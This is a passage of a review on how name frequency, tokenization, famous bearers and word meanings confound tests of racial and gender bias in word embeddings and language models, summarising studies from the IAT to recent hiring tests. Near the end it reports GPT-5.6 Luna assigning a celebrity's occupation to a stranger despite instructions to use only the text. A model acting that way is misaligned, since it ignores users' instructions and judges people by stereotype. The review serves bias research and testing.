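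The retrospective concludes that these studies together ruled out the familiarity explanation. They do seem to show that familiarity doesn't explain the whole racial effect, but not that it has no influence. Kinoshita and Peek-O'Leary (2006), in *Two bases of the compatibility effect in the Implicit Association Test (IAT)*, had people sort even and odd numbers in place of names. The effect was as large as for flowers and insects, although participants rated even and odd numbers as much closer in pleasantness than flowers and insects. Further experiments suggested that pleasantness contributed to the flower result but not to the number result, which the researchers attributed to familiarity.

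A related objection concerns salience, or how much a category stands out. Rothermund and Wentura (2004), in *Underlying processes in the implicit association test*, found that IAT effects depended on salience even when the categories had no particular association with each other. On their account, people find the test easier when the two categories that stand out share a response key. If Black names and unpleasant words both stand out to white participants, those participants could show an IAT effect without feeling any dislike.

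Greenwald, Nosek and colleagues tested the salience account in *Validity of the Salience Asymmetry Interpretation of the Implicit Association Test* by printing either the flower words or the insect words in bright red. If unpleasant words stand out more than pleasant ones, making the insects red should have increased the usual preference for flowers. Instead, the preference was smaller with red insects (384 milliseconds) than with red flowers (440 milliseconds). Rothermund, Wentura and De Houwer noted in their reply, *Validity of the Salience Asymmetry Account of the Implicit Association Test*, that both sides now accepted salience as a possible source of IAT effects. The two sides still disagreed about how important it was.

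### An association test for word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that represents a word. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe compute these vectors from a large body of text so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. For example, "violin" and "cello" have similar vectors because both appear near words such as "orchestra". Unlike a modern language model, these programs give a word the same vector in every sentence.

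The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (|u| |v|)

where |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, built a counterpart of the IAT, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which uses cosine similarity between word vectors, also called embeddings. With vectors trained on web text, they reproduced a range of IAT results, including that white names were more closely associated with pleasant words than Black names were. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a similar result for race using larger word lists for positive and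 negative emotions, but no clear difference in sentiment between men's and women's names.

To run the test on race, let X be a set of white names, Y an equally large set of Black names, A a list of pleasant words and B a list of unpleasant words. The association score of a name w is its average similarity to the pleasant words minus its average similarity to the unpleasant ones:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

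The test then compares the two sets of names and divides by the spread of the scores:

S = mean of s over X − mean of s over Y

d = S / (standard deviation of s over all the names)

Suppose each list has one entry. "Emily" has a similarity of 0.30 with "joy" and 0.10 with "grief", so its score is 0.20. "Lakisha" has similarities of 0.20 and 0.15, so its score is 0.05. The difference S is 0.15. A positive S means only that the link with pleasant words is stronger for the white names. It doesn't show that the vectors link Black names with unpleasant words, since both names here are closer to "joy" than to "grief".

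The standard deviation of 0.20 and 0.05 is 0.075, so the effect size d is 2, its highest possible value. But with one name on each side, d would be 2 for any positive difference, even 0.001. A large d means that the two sets of scores barely overlap, but the gap between them may still be tiny. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution about WEAT results in general, citing a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

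Caliskan and colleagues tested for statistical significance with a permutation test, which repeatedly divides all the names into two random groups and counts how often the difference between them is at least as large as the real one. If that rarely happens, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. But the test cannot rule out a confound such as name frequency.

### Gender scores in shuffled text

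Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, investigated whether word frequency affects scores of this kind. They studied the score of a single word x:

Bias(x) = mean of cos(x, a) over A − mean of cos(x, b) over B

This is the WEAT association score, except that A contains eight female words, such as "she", "her" and "daughter", and B contains eight male words, such as "he", "his" and "son". A positive score means that x is closer to the female words.

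Such a score did depend on how common x is, though there is no obvious reason it should. In a widely used set of GloVe vectors, roughly the 3,000 most common words scored as male on average, and less common words scored as female. In a set of word2vec vectors, the shift toward male was concentrated in the 100 most common words. Valentini and colleagues then trained new vectors with both programs on the 2021 English Wikipedia (about 1.7 billion words), and the common words again scored as male.

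This pattern could still have come from Wikipedia's text, since common words might really appear in more male contexts. To check, the researchers shuffled all the words in Wikipedia. Each word occurred as often as before, but its neighbors were now random, so "nurse" was no more likely to appear near "she" than the two words' frequencies would imply. They trained new vectors on each of five shuffled versions and averaged each word's five scores.

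After shuffling, the average score from both programs still became more male as words became more common, and the effect was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. GloVe also still gave rare words a female score on average. Shuffling removes any information about gender that comes from context and leaves only the word frequencies, so the frequencies and the way the programs use them must have produced these scores. The experiment does not prove that the whole pattern in the original Wikipedia was an artifact, because real associations could have added to it.

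Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) help explain this in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*. In shuffled text, the neighbors of a common word are a large random sample of the text, so all common words have nearly the same mix of neighbors and the programs give them similar vectors. Rare words have small, noisy samples, so their vectors are more scattered. GloVe also tends to place words of similar frequency close together. In Wikipedia, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times, which would draw common words toward "he" and, with GloVe, rare words toward "she". Similarity depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of program and training settings that the researchers tried on shuffled text.

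They also changed the frequencies directly by deleting random sentences containing "he" until the word occurred only about 10,000 times, while the count for "she" hardly changed. The remaining sentences were a random sample of the originals, so the typical context of "he" stayed the same. With GloVe, "war" and "battle" now scored as more female than "hostess", while "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". Changing how often "european" occurred had similar effects on a score comparing "african" with "european", so the problem is not specific to gender.

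### A score based on counts

Valentini and colleagues compared these results with a score that uses no vectors. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. For a word x and a list of words Y,

PMI(x, Y) = log [P(x, Y) / (P(x) P(Y))]

where P(x, Y) is the probability of finding x within a few words of any member of Y. The gender score is PMI(x, A) − PMI(x, B). Writing this out, P(x) appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves

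Bias(x) = log [P(x | A) / P(x | B)]

P(x | A) is the probability of finding x near a female word. If "nurse" makes up 20 of every million words near female words and 5 of every million near male words, its score is log(20/5), or log 4. If "nurse" became twice as common near both, its score would still be log 4. In shuffled text, "nurse" should be equally frequent near female and male words, so its expected score is close to log 1, which is zero.

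The results mostly agreed with this reasoning. The PMI score showed no clear dependence on frequency in either the original or the shuffled Wikipedia, but it leaned slightly toward male at every frequency, even in the shuffled text. Valentini and colleagues suggest that this lean comes from the difference in frequency between the male and female words themselves.

One drawback of PMI for work on names is that it counts only direct co-occurrence. If the name Emily often appears near "delightful" but never near "pleasant", a PMI test whose word list includes "pleasant" but not "delightful" will miss the connection. Word vectors can pick it up because the two adjectives occur in similar contexts. Valentini and colleagues say that testers using PMI may therefore need longer word lists.

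PMI scores are also noisy for rare words. Suppose a name occurs 100 times and the tester counts ten words on either side, which gives 2,000 neighboring words. If one word in 10,000 is on the pleasant list, the expected number of pleasant words is 0.2. Most such names would have a count of zero, and a single chance occurrence would change the score by a lot. PMI removes the systematic effect of frequency, but it is least precise for rare names, which are the names that raised the concern about frequency.

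### What follows for names

Valentini and colleagues scored the whole vocabulary for gender and showed that a score of this form can be wrong in a way a tester would not notice. They did not compare name groups or use pleasant and unpleasant words, so their experiments do not show that the racial result of Caliskan and colleagues is an artifact.

Frequency can create a false gap between name groups only if the two word lists also differ in frequency. Suppose, as an extreme case, that vectors reflect only frequency, so two words have a similarity of 0.20 if they are about equally common and 0.10 otherwise. Emily and "joy" are common, while Lakisha and "grief" are rare. Emily then scores 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, and Lakisha scores 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10. The difference S is 0.20, larger than in the earlier example, even though the vectors contain no information about race or pleasantness. If "joy"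 and "grief" were equally common, both names would score zero, however rare Lakisha was.

It isn't obvious whether the standard lists of pleasant and unpleasant words differ in frequency. In the original IAT, the pleasant list includes very common words such as "family" and "love", and the unpleasant list includes rarer ones such as "vomit" and "stink". But the unpleasant list also includes common words such as "death" and "accident". A tester could choose lists that match in frequency. They could also shuffle the training text, train new vectors and run WEAT on the same names. Any consistent gap that remained after shuffling would come from frequency.

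In the IAT, a person who prefers familiar names responds differently to Emily and Lakisha, even if race is not the reason. Shuffled text contains no such preference, so the gap associated with word frequency comes from the measure itself. It belongs in the term m in the equation for the group gap, which is the difference added by the procedure. Neither Valentini study tested language models, which compute a new vector for a word in each sentence, but other researchers have found that name frequency correlates with WEAT scores in BERT.

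### From name vectors to a model's answers

Even an accurate association score measures only what a model has learned about a name, and a biased association does not necessarily lead to a biased decision. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) compared biased associations with biased decisions in four small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The study used 470 first names ranging from almost exclusively male to almost exclusively female.

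They first looked for a direction in each model's vectors that corresponds to gender. They took nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", averaged each word's vector over thousands of Wikipedia sentences, and found the direction along which the members of the pairs differed most. How far a name's vector points in this direction is a single number measuring how feminine the name is to the model. In Llama, this number predicted whether a name was mostly female with 75.2 percent accuracy, almost the same as the 75.5 percent from the full vector. Its correlation with the percentage of people with that name who are female was 0.65. In Mistral, the correlation was only 0.40, although Mistral's answers when asked directly whether the name was male or female had a correlation of 0.91.

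The score also changed with context. The name's vector became more feminine when a sentence described the person as a nurse and more masculine when it described them as a comedian. The models' answers about gender shifted the same way, most of all for names that both men and women have. A name's score on its own can therefore differ from the gender the model infers from a résumé or biography containing that name.

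An and colleagues then gave the models 7,560 short biographies of people in 28 occupations, with names and gendered pronouns removed. They inserted each of the 470 names into every biography and asked for the person's occupation, using more than 3.5 million prompts per model. Llama identified dietitians correctly more often when they had feminine names, and pastors more often when they had masculine names. For one biography of a pastor who wrote religious books for sports fans, Llama's answer was "pastor" with the names Luis and Logan but "journalist" with Alejandra and Khadijah.

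For each occupation, the researchers calculated two correlations across the names. The first was between how feminine a name is in official records and how often the model got the occupation right, which measures bias in the answers. The second was between the femininity of the name's vector and the probability the model gave to the correct occupation. If the vectors reliably indicated bias, the two correlations would agree.

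The two measures agreed only in part, with a rank correlation across the 28 occupations of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. For pastors, Llama's figures were −0.55 for the answers and −0.65 for the vectors. For nurses, they were 0.66 and 0.12, so someone who examined only the vectors would have missed most of the bias. For professors, they were 0.04 and −0.50, so the vectors would have suggested a strong bias toward men that did not appear in the answers. An and colleagues conclude that reliably detecting bias from a model's internal representation of gender remains difficult. They acknowledge that models also treat names differently depending on their frequency and number of tokens, but they did not separate these effects from gender.

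## Name frequency and tokenization in language models

A rare name appears in fewer training passages than a common one, so a language model has less to learn from. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is also more likely to split a rare name into pieces. If the Black names on a tester's lists are rarer than the white ones, these two differences may cause part of the gap between the groups' results.

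### How a tokenizer splits names

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model. For GPT-2, they used byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighboring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text, and joins that pair into a new piece. It repeats the search with the new piece included until the vocabulary reaches a fixed size, about 50,000 pieces for GPT-2.

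Suppose a tiny text contains "Emily" 1,000 times and "Emilee" 10 times. The letters E, m, i and l appear in sequence 1,010 times, so the first three joins produce "Emil". The most common pair is then "Emil" and "y", so a fourth join makes "Emily" a single token. If the vocabulary is now full, the tokenizer splits "Emilee" into "Emil", "e" and "e". Real tokenizers are trained on far more text, in which pieces such as "lee" are common in their own right. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) gives an example in which "Emily" stays whole and "Emilee" becomes "Emi" and "lee".

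Other tokenization methods differ in detail but tend to keep frequent strings whole. BERT's tokenizer joins the pair of pieces that most increases the probability of the training text. Unigram starts with a large vocabulary and removes the least useful pieces.

A language model stores one vector for each token. A name that is a single token has its own vector, which training adjusts whenever the name appears. For a name split into several tokens, the model has to combine the vectors of the pieces, which also occur in other words. Emily may be one token and Emilee several, although a human reader would see them as two spellings of one name.

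### Which names stay whole

Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, studied 3,757 American first names in four models: BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. They labeled each name with the race its bearers most often gave on mortgage applications and the gender more common among babies given the name in 1990. They counted how often each name appeared in the models' training text, or in public reconstructions of it.

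In all four collections of text, white men's names had the highest median frequency, and men's names were more common than women's names of the same race. In OpenWebText, a reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, white men's names occurred a median of 13,593 times, Black men's names 12,138 times and Black women's names 1,034 times. Black men's names were more than five times as common as white women's. If these medians are typical, frequency is a serious confound in comparisons between white and Black women's names, or between men's and women's names, but a minor one between white and Black men's names.

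Frequent names were also more likely to be single tokens. The rank correlation between the two properties was 0.835 in BERT, 0.792 in XLNet, 0.772 in GPT-2 and 0.630 in T5.

However, the figures for Black names come from only 32 men's names and 37 women's names, compared with 2,837 white names on the list. Nayeem and Rafiei ran almost 500,000 first names, mainly from Florida's voter records, through newer tokenizers from 12 models, including GPT-5. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all 12, and 23,095 were single tokens in at least one. To compare groups, they used 7,469 fairly common names that were clearly associated with one race and one gender, including 648 Black men's names.

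| Name group | Median count in OpenWebText (Wolfe and Caliskan) | Single token in BERT (Wolfe and Caliskan) | Single token in at least one of 12 newer tokenizers (Nayeem and Rafiei) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 13,593 | 61.9% | 64.8% |
| Black men | 12,138 | 56.3% | 25.2% |
| Asian men | 4,172 | 33.1% | 57.3% |
| Hispanic men | 2,215 | 32.9% | 37.5% |
| White women | 2,142 | 30.8% | 35.1% |
| Asian women | 1,458 | 21.8% | 35.6% |
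| Black women | 1,034 | 8.1% | 12.1% |
| Hispanic women | 679 | 12.2% | 16.7% |

Black men's names were single tokens almost as often as white men's in the small sample, but less than half as often in the large one. The two percentage columns measure slightly different things, but this contrast is too large to ignore. The larger sample is more convincing, so a tester should not assume that tokenization is a problem only for women's names.

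Length and frequency explain some of the differences between groups. When Nayeem and Rafiei held both fixed in a regression, the odds that a name was a single token were still 0.42 times as high for Black names as for white names, and 3.36 times as high for men's names as for women's. But they measured frequency by the number of Florida voters with the name, not by how often it occurs in text. Men's names are much more common in training text than women's, although there are about as many women as men. The remaining differences could therefore reflect frequency in the text used to build the tokenizers.

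Whether a name is a single token also depends on the model and on the name's position in the prompt. DeepSeek's tokenizer contains 4,998 of the names as single tokens, while that of Aya, a multilingual model, contains 20,020. GPT-5's contains 13,575 if names count with any capitalization, with or without a preceding space, but 6,769 in the form that names usually take in the middle of a sentence. A list that is balanced for one model may be unbalanced for another, so testers need to run their prompts through the tokenizer of each model they test.

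### Rare names and unpleasant words

Wolfe and Caliskan also measured how much the four models' vectors for a name vary with context. They took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing the name Taylor, replaced Taylor with each of the other names, and compared each name's vectors across the sentences. Rarer names had more similar vectors from one sentence to the next. The correlation between a name's frequency and this similarity ranged from −0.523 to −0.763, depending on the model and layer. The surrounding sentence therefore had less influence on how the models represented rare names.

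The researchers interpret this as overfitting, meaning the model fitted the name too closely to the few passages in which it appeared. If so, the details of a résumé might change a model's representation of Lakisha less than its representation of Emily. But the experiment did not involve any decisions. Split names also had more similar vectors than whole ones, so the result could come from tokenization as well as frequency.

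In their best-known result, they used a WEAT-like association score and found that rarer non-white names were closer to unpleasant words in BERT, with a correlation of 0.492 between frequency and pleasantness. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because that correlation came from a list of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, and with eight of each it was −0.021. Of the six correlations for the three other models, only one was clearly positive (0.229, for T5 with the shorter lists). The correlation for XLNet with the longer lists was −0.139.

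Even the result for BERT is ambiguous. BERT may associate the rarer names with unpleasantness because they are rare or because they signal race more strongly.

A minority group's distinctive names are likely to be rare because few parents outside the group choose them. Suppose a group accounts for one in seven births. If one in 500 of its parents choose a certain name and nobody else does, the name goes to one baby in 3,500. If all parents chose it at the same rate, it would go to one baby in 500, but it would no longer signal race. Wolfe and Caliskan labeled each name with its largest group, even if that group was not a majority, so their Asian and Hispanic names could include some with many white bearers. Those names would probably be more common in English text than the other Asian and Hispanic names, and BERT might rate them as more pleasant because they are less distinctively Asian or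 Hispanic.

For more than 80 percent of the names, at least 70 percent of bearers belonged to one group, so mixed names were a minority. But the study does not include a correlation between frequency and racial distinctiveness, which would help separate the two explanations. The result also provides little evidence about Black names in particular, because 851 of the 920 non-white names were Asian or Hispanic.

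Rarity had the opposite effect for gender. The more common a woman's name was, the more closely BERT associated it with family instead of career (a correlation of −0.553). Wolfe and Caliskan suggest that frequent exposure to a female name reinforces the stereotype. A tester who uses rare women's names might therefore underestimate a model's gender bias.

The researchers acknowledge that other rare words might show the same differences. But they argue that frequency is more than a nuisance, because being underrepresented in text is part of what makes up race and gender in American culture. This resembles the "bundle of sticks" view of race.

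### Separating tokenization from race

The evidence so far concerns what happens inside a model. *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu, 2023) tests whether a name's frequency changes a model's answers, using Social IQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. One question describes a person who goes to the doctor for a checkup and learns that they need rest, then asks what the person will want to do next. The correct answer is to take time off from work, and it does not depend on the person's name.

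Researchers put the 200 most common and the 200 least common names from American birth records into questions, and tested GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa. After fine-tuning (further training on the task), the models were equally accurate for both sets. But their answers varied slightly more across rare names than across common ones, and the difference was statistically significant in all three models. Differences between men's and women's names were not significant, so frequency seems to have affected the answers more than gender did. However, the researchers did not control for race, and the rarest names may well come from different groups than the most common ones.

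An and Rudinger designed an experiment to vary race, gender and tokenization separately. They sorted names by race (white, Black, Hispanic or Asian), gender, and whether BERT's tokenizer split them into one, two or three tokens. They took up to 30 names for each of the 24 combinations, which gave 686 names. Only the three-token Asian groups had fewer than 30, with 7 men's names and 19 women's.

The researchers also used Social IQa, but generated new wrong answers by having a language model replace a few words in the correct ones. They then recorded which words made a model more likely to choose a wrong answer for which names. For example, they generated 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent" for questions about a person called Nichelle, and BERT chose 183 of them over the correct answer, a success rate of 3.4 percent for that word and name. Repeating this for 736 words gave each name a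 list of 736 success rates, called its success-rate vector. If names did not affect a model's choices, these vectors would differ only by chance.

To compare two groups, such as single-token names of Black women and white women, An and Rudinger averaged the vectors of three random names from each group. They assigned every name to the group whose average was closer and counted how often this was correct. If the groups did not differ, accuracy would be about 50 percent. They checked statistical significance with a permutation test that shuffled the names 10,000 times.

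Most comparisons gave an accuracy close to 100 percent. The method perfectly separated Black women's names from white women's names even when all were single tokens, so tokenization cannot fully explain the effect of race. It could also separate names of the same race and gender that had different numbers of tokens, so tokenization has an effect beyond those of race and gender. The main exception was single-token Asian names, for which the method could not distinguish men's names from women's.

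This is good evidence that both factors matter in BERT, but it does not show how much. The method can separate two groups perfectly even if their success rates differ only slightly, as long as the difference is consistent. A tester who found a gap between groups in hiring scores could not use these results to work out how much of it came from tokenization.

The experiment also did not control for corpus frequency. Single-token names were more common in the training text than split names, so some of the apparent effect of tokenization could be due to frequency. The vectors clustered clearly by number of tokens and only weakly by frequency, which suggests that tokenization matters more, but the researchers did not test this formally. Comparing two-token with three-token names should be a fairer test of tokenization alone, because those names had similar frequencies.

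The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were in the same direction but weaker. An and Rudinger suggest that differences in tokenizers, training methods and training text could explain this. Some groups were also small because the tokenizer that both models use keeps few women's names whole. The researchers found only 12 single-token names for Black women and 8 for Hispanic women.

They then tried to remove the differences by retraining BERT on copies of the Social IQa training questions with new names, so that every race, gender and number of tokens appeared equally often. This made the training set 16 times as large. The retrained model still treated the groups differently. They concluded that the differences come mostly from the original training and that balancing the names in a later stage is not enough to undo them. Nobody had yet shown whether balancing names in the original training text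 would work better.

An and Rudinger also point out that even if tokenization were the main cause, the model would still be unfair to the groups whose names it splits more often. Both factors had an effect, so fixing the tokenizer alone would leave some of the unfairness.

### Popularity and race in newer models

BERT and GPT-2 are very small by current standards, but Bhetwal and colleagues used newer models in their word-choice experiment. A name's popularity mattered more than race overall, but not in every model. The coefficient for popularity was clearly larger than the coefficient for a white-associated name in Phi (0.58 against 0.18), Mistral (0.41 against 0.11) and Gemma (0.27 against −0.02). The two were almost equal in Qwen (0.18 and 0.19), and both were close to zero in Llama (0.03 and −0.06).

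It is not entirely clear which models these were. The abstract mentions six, but the paper lists five, which account for all 300,000 responses at 60,000 each. The list includes Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion, while the table of coefficients names Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. The paper also does not explain how the researchers scaled popularity and race. Because a coefficient's size depends on the scale, the exact ranking of the two is not very informative.

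The task may exaggerate the importance of popularity. If a sentence says somebody is filling out their taxes, a popular name is more likely to be the right guess because more people have it, so a model that chooses it has not necessarily treated anyone better. The same preference would be harder to justify in a model that scores job applicants.

Bhetwal and colleagues found no sign that the number of tokens in a name affected the models' choices. But they judged this from a chart and then left token count out of their regression. All the names also came from the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s or the 2010s. These lists contain few of the unusual names that tokenizers split into several pieces, so they are not well suited to detecting an effect of tokenization.

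Hiring tests can also check whether name frequency could explain a gap between groups. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 chose whom to hire for 40 occupations from names in eight groups. White women's names were chosen most often for 28 occupations by GPT-3.5 and 26 by Llama 3. If the models had simply chosen common or single-token names, white men's names should have been chosen most often. Frequency may still have contributed to the gaps between white and Black names, but it cannot be the main reason white women's names were favored.

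Researchers often reuse lists of names, so any imbalance can spread from one study to the next. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé screening, uses the 320 first names from the earlier hiring study, 40 per group. A common precaution is to drop very rare names. An (2025), in *Uncovering, Understanding, and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, excludes names that occur fewer than 200 times in a voter dataset, because models might treat them differently. This cutoff removes the most extreme cases, but the median name could still occur 300 times in one group and 30,000 times in another.

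### Whole and split names of the same group

Nayeem and Rafiei ran the most direct test of tokenization in newer models. They formed 200 pairs of names, 25 for each combination of race and gender. One name in each pair was a single token in the Qwen, Llama and Ministral models they used, and the other was two or three tokens. Both names came from the same race and gender group and were similar in length, in number of voters with the name, and in how strongly they signaled race and gender, so race is unlikely to explain a difference in how a model responds to them.

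The prompts described an applicant for a fellowship, an internship or a loan, or a patient with chest discomfort. Each ended with an unfinished sentence in which the model had to describe the person with one adjective. The researchers gave every relevant adjective a weight, such as 5.00 for "excellent", 0.94 for "promising" and −3.13 for "lacking", multiplied it by the probability that the model assigned to the word, and added up the results. If a model gave these three words probabilities of 10, 20 and 5 percent, the score would be

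0.10 × 5.00 + 0.20 × 0.94 − 0.05 × 3.13 = 0.53

For patients, a higher score meant greater concern about their health.

Nayeem and Rafiei first calculated the scores from a middle layer of each model. On 100 pairs not used to design the test, whole names scored higher than split names by an average of 0.131 for fellowships, 0.072 for hiring, 0.059 for patients and 0.051 for loans. These averages come almost entirely from Qwen. For fellowships, the difference was 0.366 in Qwen, 0.026 in Llama and 0.001 in Ministral.

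The pattern was different at the output, which determines what a user sees. The average difference was no longer statistically significant for fellowships. It reversed to −0.100 for hiring and −0.213 for patients, but remained positive for loans, at 0.081. In a larger set of eight models, the split names scored significantly higher for hiring in seven, while the results for loans were mixed.

The results from the middle layers are therefore not evidence that models favor people with whole names. The researchers also chose the layer because it showed a strong effect in the other 100 pairs. Testing new names protects against a chance result, but does not make that layer representative of the model's final answer.

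In another experiment, researchers artificially changed the vectors of two names in the middle of a model, for instance making one more "competent" and the other less so. This changed which person the model chose. The result shows that a large enough difference inside the model can affect a decision, but it doesn't show that tokenization produces a difference that large.

The output results suggest that tokenization could hide racial bias as well as create the appearance of it. In Llama, split names scored 0.206 higher than whole names for hiring, so c is 0.206 in the equation for the group gap. If the tokenizer splits 90 percent of the Black names on a list but only 40 percent of the white names, the difference between x₁ and x₂ is 0.5, and tokenization raises the Black average by about 0.10 relative to the white average. If the model also scored Black applicants 0.10 lower because of race,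 the test would show almost no gap.

A tester could not apply this number to another model, or even to another version of the same one. In the middle of the base version of Qwen, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, whole names scored 1.539 higher than split names for patients. In the instruction-trained version, which has the same tokenizer, the difference was −0.056. The researchers used a different layer for each version, which may explain part of the change, but how a model handles a split name depends on its training as well as on the split.

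Nayeem and Rafiei recommend checking whether each name is a single token or is split into several, then either balancing the groups on this or analyzing whole and split names separately. They do not claim that tokenization caused the differences they found, because they could not observe how often each name appeared in the models' training text. They matched names on the number of Florida voters, but names with equally many voters can differ greatly in how often they appear in writing. One may belong to a celebrity or also be an ordinary word, which would make it more likely to be a single token and would give it other associations in the model.

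## Famous bearers, other word meanings and sentiment

Two names can be equally common in a model's training text and still have different associations. Much of what American news outlets write about anyone called Donald concerns Donald Trump, which could affect how a model treats an unknown applicant called Donald. Other names also refer to places or events. Virginia is a state, and Irma was a hurricane that struck Florida in 2017. If a tester's lists include such names, part of the measured gap between groups may come from these associations rather than from race or gender.

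One person can dominate even a common name. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, note that Donald was the 15th most common man's name in the 1990 US census, but in the news data they used, Donald Trump had 2.8 million mentions, more than seven times as many as Hillary Clinton. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of captioned images from the web, also found Trump's name more often than any other celebrity's.

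### First names in GPT-2

Shwartz and colleagues tested whether early language models connect a first name with a famous person even when the text doesn't suggest that person. They first measured next-word probabilities in GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2. After "Donald" alone, the model gave "Trump" a probability of 70.8 percent. The probability was 99.0 percent after "A new report from CNN says that Donald", and still 34.1 percent after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", which gives no reason to think of a president.

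The context could also change which person the model associated with a first name. The most likely word after "Marco" was "Rubio" in the news prompt (98.1 percent) but "Polo" in a prompt about a new biography (68.4 percent).

The training text also mattered. For people prominent in the US news, GPT2-XL's most likely continuation was the famous surname in 62.0 percent of cases after the news opening and 21.1 percent after the opening about a friend. For GPT, an older model trained on fiction, the figures were 7.0 and 1.4 percent.

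The researchers next tested whether the models, besides predicting surnames, also wrote differently about people with different names. Each model continued "[NAME] is a" 50 times per name. For every pair of names of the same gender, the researchers then used a simple classifier to predict which name a text was about from its other words. They scored the classifier with F1, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0.5 for guessing between two equally common options. With GPT2-XL, the average for all names was 0.549, close to guessing, but Donald scored 0.922 and Bernie 0.966. Virginia (0.767) and Irma (0.739) were also easier to recognize than most names, probably because of the state and the hurricane.

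A sentiment classifier also rated the texts about Donald as more negative, with an average negativity of 0.546 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.331 for all names. The standard deviation between names was 0.077, so Donald was almost three standard deviations above the average. The most negative name was Alice, at 0.620, but the researchers' lists of famous people included no Alice. A tester who only looks for celebrities' names will therefore miss some names with unusual sentiment scores.

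Shwartz and colleagues tested whether names change a model's answers to questions. They wrote 26 question templates with two people in each and counted how often swapping the two names changed the model's prediction. For models trained on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the swap changed the prediction in 7.3 to 15.7 percent of cases overall and in 24.3 to 54.4 percent for the five most sensitive templates.

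Models trained on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about whom or what a sentence refers to, were much more stable. RoBERTa-large changed its prediction in 9.8 percent of cases after training on SQuAD and in 2.5 percent after training on Winogrande. With extra training on a third dataset, RACE, the figures fell to 7.7 and 0.2 percent. The researchers suggest, without having tested it, that Winogrande contains many examples in which names refer to nobody in particular, which may have taught the model to treat them as interchangeable. The Winogrande version also answered more questions correctly (90.5 percent against 82.2), which left less room for a name to change the answer.

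### Names in sentiment and toxicity classifiers

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, had already found a similar problem in text classifiers. They took 1,000 online comments from each of four sources, replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures, and ran the results through a toxicity classifier and a sentiment classifier.

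For a typical comment, the toxicity scores of the most and least toxic versions differed by just over 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sentiment differed by 0.36 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. Averaged over many comments, single names had smaller effects, with some raising toxicity by more than 0.03 and others lowering it by almost 0.02. These shifts were still enough to move comments near the cutoff for being labeled toxic across it. The researchers estimate that changing the name could flip roughly 10 to 40 percent of toxic labels, depending on the cutoff.

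These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary names, because Prabhakaran and colleagues deliberately chose controversial people. They also acknowledge that a name should sometimes affect the score, since comparing someone to Hitler expresses a different sentiment from comparing them to Gandhi.

Their two classifiers sometimes ranked names differently. The toxicity classifier gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 and the same sentence about Rihanna 0.69, but the sentiment classifier rated the sentence about Rihanna as more negative (−0.60 against −0.30). A tester therefore can't measure how negative a name is with one model and assume that the result applies to another.

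### Do current models still do this?

No published study appears to have repeated the first-name experiments on current models. The closest evidence comes from *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna in October 2026 with the names of 995 public figures.

In one experiment, the models read a short note about a job applicant that mentioned only hobbies, and rated the applicant's suitability for leadership from 1 to 10. Compared with an unrelated invented name, a celebrity's full name raised the rating by 0.28 points in Gemini and 0.22 in GPT-5.6 Luna. The Gemini result held up on a held-out set of names. On those names, the GPT effect was in the same direction but was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Claude showed no effect, but it gave almost every applicant a 5, so the experiment was unlikely to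 detect one.

Sharing only a first name with a celebrity had no reliable effect on the ratings in any of the three models. This suggests that a Donald Baker would not be treated like Donald Trump. However, Wang and Song always paired the borrowed first name with a new surname, so they did not test prompts containing only "Donald". They also averaged over all 995 figures, many of whom presumably have ordinary first names. A large effect for a few unmistakable names, such as Shaquille, could disappear in that average.

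Their other results suggest that famous names matter most when a prompt gives little information about the person. When a text gave someone's occupation, age and country, no model replaced them with the celebrity's. When the text left them out, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percent of the time, despite instructions to use only the text. For example, it classified someone named Sheryl Crow who "likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden" as an entertainer. The bicycle prompt, which contained only a name, would be more vulnerable to this than a detailed résumé.

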